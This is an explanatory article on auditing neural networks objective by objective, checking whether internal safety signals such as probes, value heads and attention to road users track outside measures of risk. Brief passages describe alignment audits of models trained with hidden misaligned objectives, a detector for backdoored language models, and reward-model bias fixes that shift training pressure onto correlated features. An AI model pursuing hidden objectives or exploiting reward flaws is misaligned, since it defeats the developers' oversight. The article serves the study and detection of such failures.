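# Per-objective auditing of neural networks: checking whether a model's internal safety signals still track what they are meant to measure

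## What a per-objective audit measures

A per-objective audit examines a trained neural network one objective at a time. An objective is one named thing that developers train or score the model on. A driving system's objectives might be to avoid collisions, make progress along its route and keep its passengers comfortable, while a chatbot's might be to be helpful and harmless. For each objective, an auditor looks inside the network for the quantity that seems to serve it, compares that quantity with a measurement that doesn't depend on the network, and then alters the quantity to see whether the network's behaviour changes. The audit is meant to catch models that score well overall even though the internal quantity that should respond to danger responds to something else.

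### Why a good total can hide a failure

Models with several objectives are the normal case. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm needs a single number at each step. Developers usually produce that number by adding. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) gives the usual form, a weighted sum of K sub-rewards:

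r = α_1 r_1 + α_2 r_2 + … + α_K r_K

The same paper describes how the list tends to grow. A team trains an agent to optimise one metric, then finds other metrics it also has to protect.

If an agent gains two points of progress and loses two points of safety, its total reward stays the same, so the total alone can't reveal either change. The paper therefore reports the total for each sub-reward separately, and illustrates this with four simulated bodies, from a pole balancing on a cart to a humanoid. Each earned a mixture of its ordinary task reward and a count of the safety constraints it satisfied. As the researchers raised the weight on the constraints, the agents soon began to respect them, but too much weight quickly made them worse at the task.

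Some rules for combining objectives are more sophisticated than a weighted sum. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) points out that a weighted sum can miss some of the best available trade-offs, whatever the weights. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) discusses rules that push up the worst-scoring objective, or that subtract a penalty when the objectives disagree. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps safety out of the combination and requires the learner to commit zero constraint violations under every policy it runs, whatever the other objectives might gain. All of these rules still depend on the individual numbers being right. For example, a rule that raises the lowest score won't protect a pedestrian if the safety score wrongly stays high when one is ahead.

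Scoring behaviour separately for each objective is a big improvement, and sometimes it will be enough, but it measures only what happened during the test. A car whose danger signal ignores pedestrians will look safe on any route without pedestrians. Models can also behave similarly while differing internally. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three driving agents that were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy but distributed their attention over the road quite differently.

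### Signal, reference measure and tracking

For an input x, such as a traffic scene or a chatbot's answer, the objective signal s_k(x) is the internal quantity that the audit assigns to objective k.

Sometimes the network's design supplies the signal. A head is a small output layer that turns the network's last internal state into one score. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) analyses the linear case, in which the head multiplies each number in that state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. ArmoRM is a reward model, a network that scores responses so that developers can train a language model on the scores. It has nineteen named scores of this kind, so each name already has a signal.

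Most networks have nothing so convenient, so the auditor has to pick a candidate from the activations, the numbers that the network's units produce while it processes x. The candidate might be a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of those numbers), a single learned feature, or the share of attention that falls on other cars. Attention is the weighting that many networks apply to the parts of their input.

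The reference measure f_k(x) quantifies the feature the objective is about, and it has to come from outside the model. Examples include time to collision, computed from the positions and speeds in a simulator, and a human rating of how harmful an answer is.

Tracking is a reliable statistical link between signal and reference measure. The audit computes it separately for each objective, over some set of inputs D:

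T_k(D) = correlation of s_k(x) with f_k(x), for x in D

A common choice for T_k is Spearman's rank correlation, which Benabdelouahad and colleagues use to compare attention with collision risk. The auditor replaces each value with its rank and correlates the ranks. The result is +1 when the signal and the reference measure put the inputs in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when neither order helps predict the other. Ranks suit this work because the units of an internal signal are arbitrary. But ranks discard magnitude, so a danger signal that orders every scene correctly but never rises high enough to trigger the brakes still scores +1.

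Divergence means that a signal's tracking weakens, disappears or reverses when the model, its training or the data change. Establishing divergence requires at least two values of T_k, because a single low value shows only that the signal does not track, which may have been true all along.

### A constructed example

Suppose an auditor has 100 traffic scenes, 50 hazardous and 50 safe, and finds an internal signal that detects brake lights but looks like a danger detector. Most hazards in these scenes are cars braking ahead, so the signal predicts danger well. The auditor then collects 100 new scenes in which the hazards are pedestrians, and brake lights are as common in the safe scenes as in the hazardous ones.

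| Scenes | Signal fires, hazardous | Signal fires, safe | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: hazards are mostly braking cars | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.8 |
| New: hazards are pedestrians | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0 |

Because half the scenes are hazardous and the signal fires half the time, the correlation equals the difference between the two firing rates, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first row and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the second.

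Suppose that pedestrian scenes make up 1% of a large test set. The signal classifies 90% of the original scenes correctly but only 50% of the pedestrian scenes, so its accuracy over the whole set falls from 90% to 89.6%. If safety is one of three equally weighted terms in a total score, and the other two don't change, the total drops by a little over a tenth of a point, which is too little to notice. The tracking statistic doesn't reveal the failure either if the auditor pools all the scenes, since the correlation over the mixed set is still 0.79. So besides examining each objective separately, the auditor has to separate the conditions under which the signal might fail, and that requires some idea of what those conditions are.

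### Readable, tracking, used

Three questions about a signal are easily confused: whether an outside tool can read the relevant information from the activations, whether the signal varies with the reference measure, and whether the model uses the signal. Almost any combination of answers is possible, and each question requires a different tool.

To measure readability, auditors usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the network's activations. The auditor records the activations h for a set of labelled inputs, such as hazardous and safe scenes, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b predicts the label. If the probe does well on new inputs, the information can be read from the activations. The probe is deliberately simple because a powerful one might compute the answer itself. Lee and Kondor remark that a linear probe is hard to confuse with a large network that solves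 the task on its own.

A probe's raw accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments in which probes extracted a good deal of information from randomised networks. Hewitt and Liang introduced a control that trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. The difference, which they call selectivity, is small when the probe has merely memorised its examples. The control works best for properties of single words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences, which is a problem for safety work because harmfulness is usually a property of a whole passage.

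Unlike a probe, which finds only what the auditor already has labels for, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that represents the activations using a few features from a very large dictionary, and it learns by reconstructing the original activations from those features. The auditor can then inspect each feature, and one that activates on hazards is a candidate signal.

The rewriting loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that inserting a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The paper also reports that autoencoders trained on general text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have one. Failing to find a safety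 feature is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

The correlation T_k measures tracking, which is different from readability. An auditor tests readability by fitting a probe to the labels, but computes T_k from the objective signal as the model produces it. In the brake-light example, a probe might well detect pedestrians from a direction in the activations that does not affect the danger signal. The information would then be readable even though the signal's correlation was 0.

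Neither result shows whether the model uses the signal. Belinkov describes the clearest demonstration, in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets where every example had the same value of some property, which made the property useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

To test whether a model uses a signal, the auditor has to examine how the signal affects the output. Attribution takes little computation and calculates how much each component adds to an output without changing the network. For a linear head, the direct contributions sum exactly to the score, but they leave out a component's effects through later components. Methods that estimate the full effect from gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each activation) are first-order approximations, which Sharkey and colleagues say are sometimes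 poor. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that different attribution methods can also disagree substantially on the same input, and conclude that attribution alone cannot determine what a model uses.

Activation patching changes a component's activation directly. The auditor saves the activation from a run on one input, substitutes it for the normal activation in a run on a second input, and measures how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" and checking whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. The test identifies components that account for the difference between the two prompts, but not those that handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

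A related test deletes the signal. With a probe direction w, the auditor replaces h by

h − (h·w / w·w) w

which removes everything that lies along w and leaves the rest alone. If behaviour changes, something along w mattered. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information in a second place. A deletion may also damage neighbouring concepts, so a positive result needs care too.

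Suppose the auditor patches the brake-light signal from a hazardous scene into a safe one, and the car slows down. This shows that the model uses the signal, but the signal is unrelated to danger when the danger is a pedestrian. Showing that a model uses a signal is reassuring only if the signal tracks what it is meant to measure.

How much the third question matters depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues list evaluating safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses of probing. They also describe a linear detector for backdoored language models, which behave normally until a trigger appears. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. These two points are consistent because an alarm only needs the information to be readable,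 while a claim that the model's own safety objective is working also requires that the signal track what it is meant to measure and that the model use it.

### How tracking breaks

The brake-light case combines two causes: the signal followed a correlated stand-in from the beginning, and a change in the data exposed this. Image classifiers also rely on stand-ins. Sharkey and colleagues mention classifiers that recognize fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

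The data can change without anyone intending it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between the responses on which researchers audit a reward model and the responses a language model produces as it is trained towards high reward. A signal that tracks its target on the audited responses may not do so on the responses produced in training. The paper also argues that fixing one bias, such as a reward model's reliance on length, can redirect training pressure onto a correlated feature. An audit that measured only length would miss this shift and count the fix as a success.

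Changing the reward alone can reverse the correlation between risk and attention. In several of the driving scenarios, two agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards showed correlations of opposite sign.

Further training can also produce false signs of divergence. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard assumptions, if two networks give identical output scores, their final internal states are related by an invertible linear map (plus a shift, in the general case). The states need not be the same, so a direction that represents danger in one network may represent something else in the other. Barez and colleagues note that the directions of some features can rotate during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. An auditor who keeps using the old direction might see the correlation collapse even though the network still represents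 the information in a direction a few degrees away. It makes sense to refit the probe before reporting a divergence.

Sometimes the reference measure is wrong. Sharkey and colleagues report that, on a standard test of grammatical acceptability, researchers found a single autoencoder feature that was more accurate than the official labels. An audit against those labels would have counted the feature as wrong where the labels were wrong. Label errors can also make a signal look better than it is. If the people labelling traffic scenes mark every lit brake light as a hazard, a brake-light detector will match their labels very closely, even in scenes with no hazard.

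### One practice, several names

Work of this kind is spread over several fields, and none of them appears to use "per-objective audit" as an established term. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the term "multi-objective evaluation" and mostly measure returns and constraint violations, which describe behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of networks, have relevant tools such as probes and patching, but they often apply them to grammar or factual knowledge.

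The nearest established term in language-model work is "alignment audit". *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits it to Marks and colleagues and describes it as a systematic investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden misaligned objectives. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model with a hidden objective and having four teams investigate it blind. Whereas an alignment audit looks for undeclared objectives, a per-objective audit starts from the list of declared ones and checks whether each still has a working signal.

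*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a method for checking how language models refuse dangerous biology requests, uses "divergence" in a different sense, to mean a mismatch within a single response, as when a model refuses in words while its hazard-related features keep firing. Its score runs from 0, where words and features agree, to 2. The score compares the model's internal features with its own output and uses no outside reference measure, so a model that missed a hazard in both places could still get a low score.

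## Reinforcement learners with a separate value estimate for each reward term

Developers can build a reinforcement learner that has an objective signal for every term in its reward, which spares the auditor from searching the activations for one. They do this by splitting the agent's value function, its estimate of the reward still to come. The usual value function, Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, the rule by which it picks actions:

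Q(s, a) = E[r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …]

Here r_t is the reward t steps from now, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. As with the total reward, a gain in progress can hide a loss of safety in this single number.

### Why the parts sum to the whole

Suppose the reward is the usual weighted sum, r = w_1 r_1 + … + w_m r_m. For each term, let Q_i(s, a) be the expected discounted total of r_i alone, for an agent that follows the same policy as before. Then

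Q(s, a) = w_1 Q_1(s, a) + … + w_m Q_m(s, a)

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves in a few lines that the Q-value of a weighted sum of reward terms is the weighted sum of the terms' own Q-values. The proof substitutes the weighted sum into the definition of Q, regroups it so that each term has its own sum over time, and uses the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The terms don't have to be independent, so the identity holds even if driving fast brings both more progress and more crashes. Each term can be any function of state and action, provided that the reward adds them up. If the reward were instead the lowest of several scores, the identity would generally fail, because the average of a minimum is generally not the minimum of the averages.

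An audit needs every Q_i to refer to the same policy, the one the agent actually follows. An earlier design, the hybrid reward architecture, trains each estimate as if the agent were going to pursue only that one reward term from now on. The safety estimate for a car at the top of a steep hill might then be very high even though the car is about to accelerate, because a policy that optimized only safety would stop the car.

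The agent learns its estimates from experience. After each step it has a record of the state s, the action a, the reward terms and the next state s′. It samples a next action a′ from its policy and computes a target for each term:

y_i = r_i + γ Q_i(s′, a′)

It then adjusts the network to reduce ½(Q_i(s, a) − y_i)², half the squared difference between the old estimate and the target. Using the same a′ for every term ensures that all the estimates are for the same policy.

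Suppose γ = 0.9, there are two reward terms with weight 1, and a car earns 1 for progress and 0 for safety on one step. If the value estimates for the next state are 20 for progress and −10 for safety, the targets are 1 + 18 = 19 and 0 − 9 = −9. They add up to 10, the same target that a single value function would use (1 + 0.9 × 10), but the separate estimates also show that the agent expects negative safety reward later.

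### From faster learning to explanation

The first uses of split rewards had nothing to do with auditing. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), papers from 2003 and 2017 used them to speed up learning, and Erwig and colleagues turned them into a tool for explanation in 2018. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed this into a way of explaining why an agent prefers one action to another. The method subtracts the estimates term by term:

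Δ_i = Q_i(s, a_1) − Q_i(s, a_2)

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent playing a video game with separate "Gopher" and "Ground" rewards. The agent's value estimate for moving left was 0.396 higher than for moving left while firing on the Gopher term and 0.047 lower on the Ground term, so it moved left because of the Gopher term.

A full list of differences becomes hard to read when there are many reward terms. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason for using a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* drew the estimates as a set of bars for each action, and its user study found that the bars contributed to people's understanding of the agent.

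But these methods explain one decision at a time. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue in *BXRL* that some faults can't be seen in a single decision. They imagine a music recommender that answers 10% of queries with the same song. Only the pattern needs explaining, because no single recommendation is wrong. Safety problems can also appear only as patterns, so an auditor needs statistics over many states.

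### SAC-D

MacGlashan and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, built tools to find out why agents fail to learn, and these tools come closer to an audit. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with two kinds of network, an actor (the policy) and critics that estimate Q. The actor learns by shifting its actions in the direction that raises the critics' estimates. SAC also adds a reward bonus for randomness in the actions, to keep the agent exploring.

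Their version, SAC-D, gives the critic one head for each reward term and one for the randomness bonus. It also needed two other changes.

SAC has two critics and uses the lower of their value estimates, because an actor trained to choose actions with high estimates will also favor actions whose values are overestimated. SAC-D finds the critic with the lower total and uses all of that critic's estimates. Taking the lower estimate separately for each reward term would make the total too pessimistic. Suppose one critic's estimates are 3 and −2, for a total of 1, and the other's are 1 and 1, for a total of 2. Taking the lower estimate for each term gives 1 and −2, for a total of −1, which is lower than either critic's total.

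The heads share most of the network, so an adjustment that improves one estimate can damage another. To reduce this interference, MacGlashan and colleagues also added conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which reweights the adjustments to favour the term that would otherwise improve least.

On eight simulated control tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad slightly outperformed ordinary SAC overall, though its scores varied more, while a version with neither change did significantly worse. So an auditable agent need not perform worse, but it takes longer to train. On a walking task, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26.

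SAC-D did badly on Ant, a four-legged robot whose episodes rarely end in failure, until CAGrad was added. The few failures in the training data produced very large errors in the separate value estimates and destabilised learning. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAC may have suffered less because some of the reward terms partly cancel in the total. Serious accidents are also usually rare, so a safety head may be least reliable in the very states an auditor cares about.

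### A large value can have almost no influence

It is tempting to read the size of an estimate as its importance, so that if safety makes up most of Q, the agent must care mostly about safety. MacGlashan and colleagues' influence measure shows why this is wrong. For a term i, let Q_¬i be the total with that term left out. The influence of the term in state s is

I_i(s) = λ ‖∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s, a)‖

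where a is the action the policy currently picks, λ is a step size, and ∇_a gives the direction and steepness of the fastest increase in value as the action changes. The formula measures how far the next adjustment to the action would move if the term were absent. Since Q and Q_¬i differ only by w_i Q_i, it simplifies to

I_i(s) = λ ‖w_i ∇_a Q_i(s, a)‖

A term's influence depends on how steeply its value changes with the action, not on how large the value is. Suppose a car's only action is how far to press the accelerator, from 0 to 1, with a safety value of 100 − 0.1a and a progress value of 2 + 3a. Safety supplies more than 95% of the total value, but the slopes have magnitudes 0.1 and 3, so safety has only about 3% of the influence and the car will learn to press harder. The safety estimate is nearly the same for every action, which might be correct on an empty road but means the safety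 head is failing if there is a pedestrian ahead.

The percentage in this example is what MacGlashan and colleagues call fractional influence, which is each term's influence divided by the sum of all the terms' influences. An auditor should also look at the raw influence values, since safety's share can fall just because progress has become steeper.

Influence is a simplified substitute for finding the best policy with and without the term and comparing the actions they choose. In that full comparison, a term can matter little because another outweighs it, but the influence formula contains only the term's own slope. The formula also describes only small changes around the current action. In an actor-critic agent, influence measures the pressure a term exerts on the policy during training. Only the actor chooses actions after training, so altering the safety head of a finished SAC-D agent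 wouldn't change its behaviour.

### What the separate estimates revealed

MacGlashan and colleagues tried their tools on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and walking over obstacles. Their algorithm eventually learned both without special help, so the experiments demonstrate diagnosis rather than the rescue of failed projects.

For the spacecraft, they compared each estimate with the discounted reward that the agent later received for that term. This is a tracking check, with the later reward as the reference measure. Most of the estimates matched well, but the landing estimate went flat near the end of each episode. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward, and the agent's observations stay constant during the wait, so they don't indicate how close the reward is.

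The researchers fixed this by adding an input that counts the time since the craft stopped moving. They trained one landing estimate with the timer and one without, and tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. With the timer, the average correlation between estimate and later reward rose from 0.521 to 0.996, and the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05. This agent already landed successfully, so its total score would have given little reason to look for the fault.

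The crash estimate had a different problem. The crash term can only be zero or negative, but once the agent had learned to land, its estimate fluctuated around zero and was sometimes positive. A positive estimate must be wrong, so no outside measurement is needed to detect the error. The problem was most pronounced when MacGlashan and colleagues cut the agent's store of past experience from the usual million steps to 20,000. They capped the training targets at zero and penalised positive estimates, which made the estimate easier to interpret but didn't improve the agent's flying.

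The walker experiment suggests that a safety term can be too influential as well as too weak. The measure showed that, early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward. The estimate of forward progress stayed near zero because the agent had learned to avoid falling by standing still. When the researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1, the agents made significantly more forward progress early on.

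Influence also varies within a single episode. In one walking run, forward progress had the most influence except when the walker was about to fall into a pit and after it got stuck. This is the desired pattern, although it comes from a single trajectory. Changes over training are harder to interpret. The influence of the spacecraft's crash term began high and then declined, which MacGlashan and colleagues read as a sign that the agent learned early to avoid crashing. A decline could equally mean that a safety term has stopped working, so an auditor would also have to check the crash rate.

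The method needs a reward that is a sum of known terms, and it describes only the current policy. Recalculating the total with different weights shows how it would shift, but doesn't predict what the agent would do after retraining with those weights. More seriously for safety, these checks used the agent's own reward term as the reference measure. If a designer's crash penalty omits collisions with pedestrians, a safety head could predict the penalty perfectly and still not reflect the risk of hitting pedestrians.

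### Separate task and safety estimates in VADAR

A recent robotics method uses the same idea to make training more robust. Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *VADAR*, mainly address long tasks that divide into subgoals, with a value estimate for each subgoal, but they also test a version with one estimate for the task and one for safety. The agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position without touching a circular obstacle. The task reward is −1 per step until the block covers at least 95% of the target, and +5 after that. The safety reward is −5 on contact with the obstacle and shrinks to zero across a margin around it. The policy trains to maximise

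Q_task + λ Q_safety

where λ is now the weight on safety. Saxena and colleagues compared this with ordinary SAC trained on the summed reward, counting an episode as a success only if the block reached its target without a collision. At small values of λ the two did about equally well. At λ = 5 and above, ordinary SAC collapsed to almost no successes, while the agent with separate estimates got only moderately worse at 5 and still made progress at 10.

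This is a little surprising, because the identity above implies that the two totals should be equal for fixed weights. Saxena and colleagues prove the same identity, but point out that it holds for exact values, while their estimates are approximate and partly capped. They conjecture that separate estimates learn better because their training targets don't include λ. With a single estimate and λ = 10, a contact is penalized by 50 while finishing the task earns 5 per step, and one output has to fit both.

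These success rates support splitting the estimates as a training method, but they don't show that the safety estimate tracks the obstacle. Checking that would require the width of the safety margin, which the paper gives as 40 pixels in one place and 10 in another.

### A safety value compared with distance to the hazard

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, do compare a learned safety value with something outside the model. Their value V(s) is a score for each state, higher for safer ones, and the network that produces it gets no information about the agent's actions. It learns from pairs of short clips labelled only with which clip is safer. The probability it assigns to clip A being safer than clip B is

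1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

where V_A and V_B are the sums of V over the states in each clip. The labels come from the simulator's cost function, not from people. Haroon and Fleming use the value to select safe recordings, from which an agent then learns by imitation.

In one of their tasks, a robot has to reach a goal without entering circular hazard zones. They recorded 100 runs in each of three random layouts and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the value of each visited state and its distance from the nearest hazard. They then set the velocity to zero in the same states and recalculated the correlation. They also averaged the values within each cell of a grid so that heavily visited places counted no more than others.

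| Layout | Visited states | Same states, zero velocity | Grid averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The network never received a map of the hazards, so even moderate correlations show that it learned something about where they are. Still, a correlation of 0.20 looks poor for a safety signal.

Some of the shortfall probably comes from the training method. Clip comparisons constrain only the sums. If two states always occur together, raising the value of one by 1 and lowering the other's by 1 changes no comparison. Haroon and Fleming therefore rely on averages over whole recordings, and there the score does much better: its rank correlation with actual cost lies between −0.55 and −0.93 across their tasks. (The sign is negative because safer recordings cost less.)

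The zero-velocity test suggests another reason. Haroon and Fleming conclude that the value reflects both proximity and motion, since stopping the robot would not change it if it depended on position alone. They say that the correlation "largely collapses" without motion. This fits the first layout, but the drop is smaller in the second and slight in the third. The network may also have seen few stationary robots in those positions, in which case its output there may be partly noise.

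If the value does respond to motion, a low correlation with distance need not be a fault, because risk depends on motion too. Consider four constructed situations:

| Situation | Distance to hazard | Approach speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 m | 1 m/s | 5 s |
| B | 10 m | 10 m/s | 1 s |
| C | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2 s |
| D | 30 m | 10 m/s | 3 s |

A safety signal that ranks these cases perfectly by time to collision has a rank correlation of −0.2 with distance, while a signal that reports only distance has a correlation of +1. An auditor who used distance as the reference measure would reject the better signal and approve the worse one.

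Time to collision also has gaps. It is infinite for a car driving alongside a cyclist with a few centimetres to spare. Haroon and Fleming also measured how soon a violation followed. On all nine tasks they examined, the average value was two to four standard deviations lower in states just before a violation than in states far from one. I would give this result more weight than the distance correlations as evidence of an early warning, although it depends on how the recorded agents behaved, because a skilled driver can pass close to danger many times without a violation.

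When a reference measure is incomplete, an auditor can always blame a disappointing correlation on something it left out, so that explanation has to be tested. If motion weakens the link between the signal and distance, the correlation should rise among states where the robot approaches the hazard at about the same speed, because distance alone then determines the time to collision. If the correlation stays at 0.20 among those states, the problem is probably in the signal.

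## Attention to other road users in three driving agents

Most reinforcement learning agents have no separate safety estimate, so an auditor has to choose another signal for the safety objective. Benabdelouahad and colleagues chose the share of attention on other road users and compared it with collision risk in three driving agents trained with different rewards.

*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulation framework behind these agents. The framework replays real nine-second drives from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in steps of a tenth of a second. For the first second, the car repeats what the human driver did. The agent then controls acceleration and steering for up to 80 steps. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does, so a car behind may run into an agent that drives more slowly than the human did. The agent receives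 a list of positions, speeds, road points and traffic lights, without camera images.

### The three rewards

The basic reward only punishes failures:

r_basic = −collision − off-road − red light

Each name stands for 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 otherwise. The minimal reward (which, despite its name, has more terms) adds an incentive to follow the route:

r_minimal = r_basic − 0.2 × off-route + 0.2 × progress

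Progress is 1 whenever the car is further along its route than it was one step earlier. The complete reward adds three more terms:

r_complete = r_minimal + 0.2 × comfort − 0.1 × speeding − 0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5)

TTC is the time to collision in seconds. The last term is zero when a collision is at least 1.5 seconds away and grows steadily as the time shrinks, so a TTC of 0.75 seconds reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 per step. The complete agent therefore loses reward for coming close to a collision, while the other two lose reward only if they collide.

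The three rewards led to accuracies of 96.73%, 97.26% and 97.44%, each averaged over three training runs. Accuracy here means the percentage of drives that the agent finishes without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light. It captures little of how the agents drive. Charraut and colleagues also compared a reward that punishes only failures with one that adds navigation, and found the same two accuracies, 96.73% and 97.26%. But the first agent covered on average 79% of the human driver's distance and the second 165%.

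### From 280 tokens to a share of attention

The network receives each scene as 280 tokens, each a short list of numbers describing one thing. Five tokens describe the agent's own car, one for each of five recent moments. Another 40 describe the eight nearest road users (again five each), 25 describe five traffic lights, 200 describe the road and 10 describe the planned route.

To read this input, the network uses 16 learned queries, which are lists of numbers that stay the same for every scene. Each token supplies a matching list called a key. The network multiplies each query by each key entry by entry, adds up the products, and turns the results into weights:

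A = softmax(QKᵀ / √16)

Q holds the queries and K the keys, and 16 is the length of each list. The softmax function makes every weight positive and makes the weights for each query sum to 1. Benabdelouahad and colleagues took these weights from the first layer that reads the tokens, averaged them over the queries and over the parallel copies of the calculation, and summed them by category. The total for other road users is the objective signal for collision avoidance.

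| Category | Share of all tokens | Attention, minimal agent | Attention, complete agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road users | 14.3% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Road points | 71.4% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Route points | 3.6% | 33.5% | 16.4% |

In both agents, other road users get well under half the attention they would receive if the network spread attention evenly over the tokens, while route points get several times their even share.

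The basic agent, which earns nothing for following its route, gave the route 7.1% of its attention. Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that route attention follows the navigation content of the reward. The minimal agent's higher share of 33.5% fits this, although they ran the basic agent on only 3 scenarios (157 steps, with two crashes) and the others on 50. The drop to 16.4% in the complete agent needs a different explanation, because the minimal and complete rewards contain the same navigation terms. Since the shares sum to 1, one of the complete reward's three added terms may have lowered the route's share by drawing attention elsewhere.

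### The risk score and its blind spots

For the reference measure, the researchers calculated the time to collision with each nearby road user, took the shortest, and converted it to a score between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − TTC/3, limited to the range 0 to 1

The risk R is 0 when a collision is three or more seconds away. A moment counts as calm when R is below 0.2 (a time to collision of more than 2.4 seconds) and as high-risk when R is above 0.7 (less than 0.9 seconds).

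The score comes from the simulator, but the complete agent was trained with a penalty based on the same time-to-collision calculation, so any hazard the calculation misses is also missing from the reward.

The printed formula gives some reason to worry about this. It divides the gap between two vehicles by their closing speed, which it defines as

(v_ego − v_other) × cos(Δθ)

The paper doesn't define Δθ, but it uses θ for a vehicle's heading. If Δθ is the difference between the two headings, the formula works for a slower car ahead in the same lane and fails in other cases. For two cars approaching head-on at 10 m/s each, it gives (10 − 10) × (−1) = 0, although the true closing speed is 20 m/s. It also gives 0 for a pedestrian crossing at a right angle, because the cosine of 90° is 0. In both cases the risk score would be 0 until the crash. The researchers' software may still handle these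 cases correctly, which an auditor could check by running a few known collisions through it.

### Why each drive gets its own correlation

The obvious way to measure tracking is to put all the timesteps from all the drives together and correlate risk with attention. A small constructed example shows what can go wrong:

| Drive | Risk at three moments | Attention to other road users |
|---|---|---|
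| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 8%, 9%, 10% |
| B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3%, 4%, 5% |

Within each drive, attention always rises with risk, so Spearman's correlation is +1. Across all six moments it is −0.54, because attention on other road users is lower throughout drive B, the riskier drive. Perhaps drive B takes place at a complicated junction with more road for the agent to attend to.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues therefore calculated a separate correlation ρ for every scenario. They left out scenarios where the risk hardly changed (those in which its standard deviation was 0.2 or less), since a signal can't follow something that stays still. This left 31 of the 50 scenarios for the complete agent. They then combined the correlations with the Fisher z-transform:

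z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

One averages the z values and converts the average back into a correlation. The transform helps because correlations bunch up near ±1, where a small change in ρ reflects a large change in how closely two quantities agree. Raising ρ from 0.90 to 0.95 increases z by 0.36, while raising it from 0 to 0.05 increases z by only 0.05. With n independent observations, the sampling error of z is also about 1/√(n − 3) at every value.

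For the complete agent, the combined correlation was 0.291 (95% interval 0.125 to 0.442), while pooling all the timesteps gave 0.088. The paper attributes the whole difference to an error caused by pooling, but the pooled figure also includes the 19 scenarios with little change in risk, which the combined figure leaves out. Pooling only the other 31 scenarios would have separated the two effects.

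The correlation fell only slightly, from 0.262 to 0.247, when the researchers adjusted for the number of road users. This adjustment addresses the possibility that dangerous moments simply have more road users nearby, which would automatically raise those users' share of attention.

The correlations also vary widely around their average of 0.291. If the interval reflects the spread between scenarios, as its width suggests, the z values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and roughly a third of the scenarios have correlations below −0.2 or above 0.66. So the signal tracks risk well in some scenarios, but in a few it tends to fall as risk rises.

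The paper also reports that, in the 16 scenarios where the complete agent's correlation was above 0.3, its attention to other road users was 77% higher at high risk than in calm moments. The researchers selected those scenarios for a strong positive relationship, so the increase is less impressive than it sounds. The paper describes them as 57% of the scenarios with enough variation in risk, but 16 of 31 is 52%. The 57% figure matches 16 of 28, and 28 is the number of scenarios that qualified for the minimal agent.

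### Attention on a quiet road

In scenario s002, the complete and minimal agents have almost identical correlations (0.769 and 0.765), but in calm moments the complete agent gives 14.4% of its attention to other road users and the minimal agent gives 7.7%. The researchers call the complete agent's higher resting level a vigilance prior and attribute it to the time-to-collision penalty. They argue that because this penalty begins before any contact, it teaches the agent that other road users always matter.

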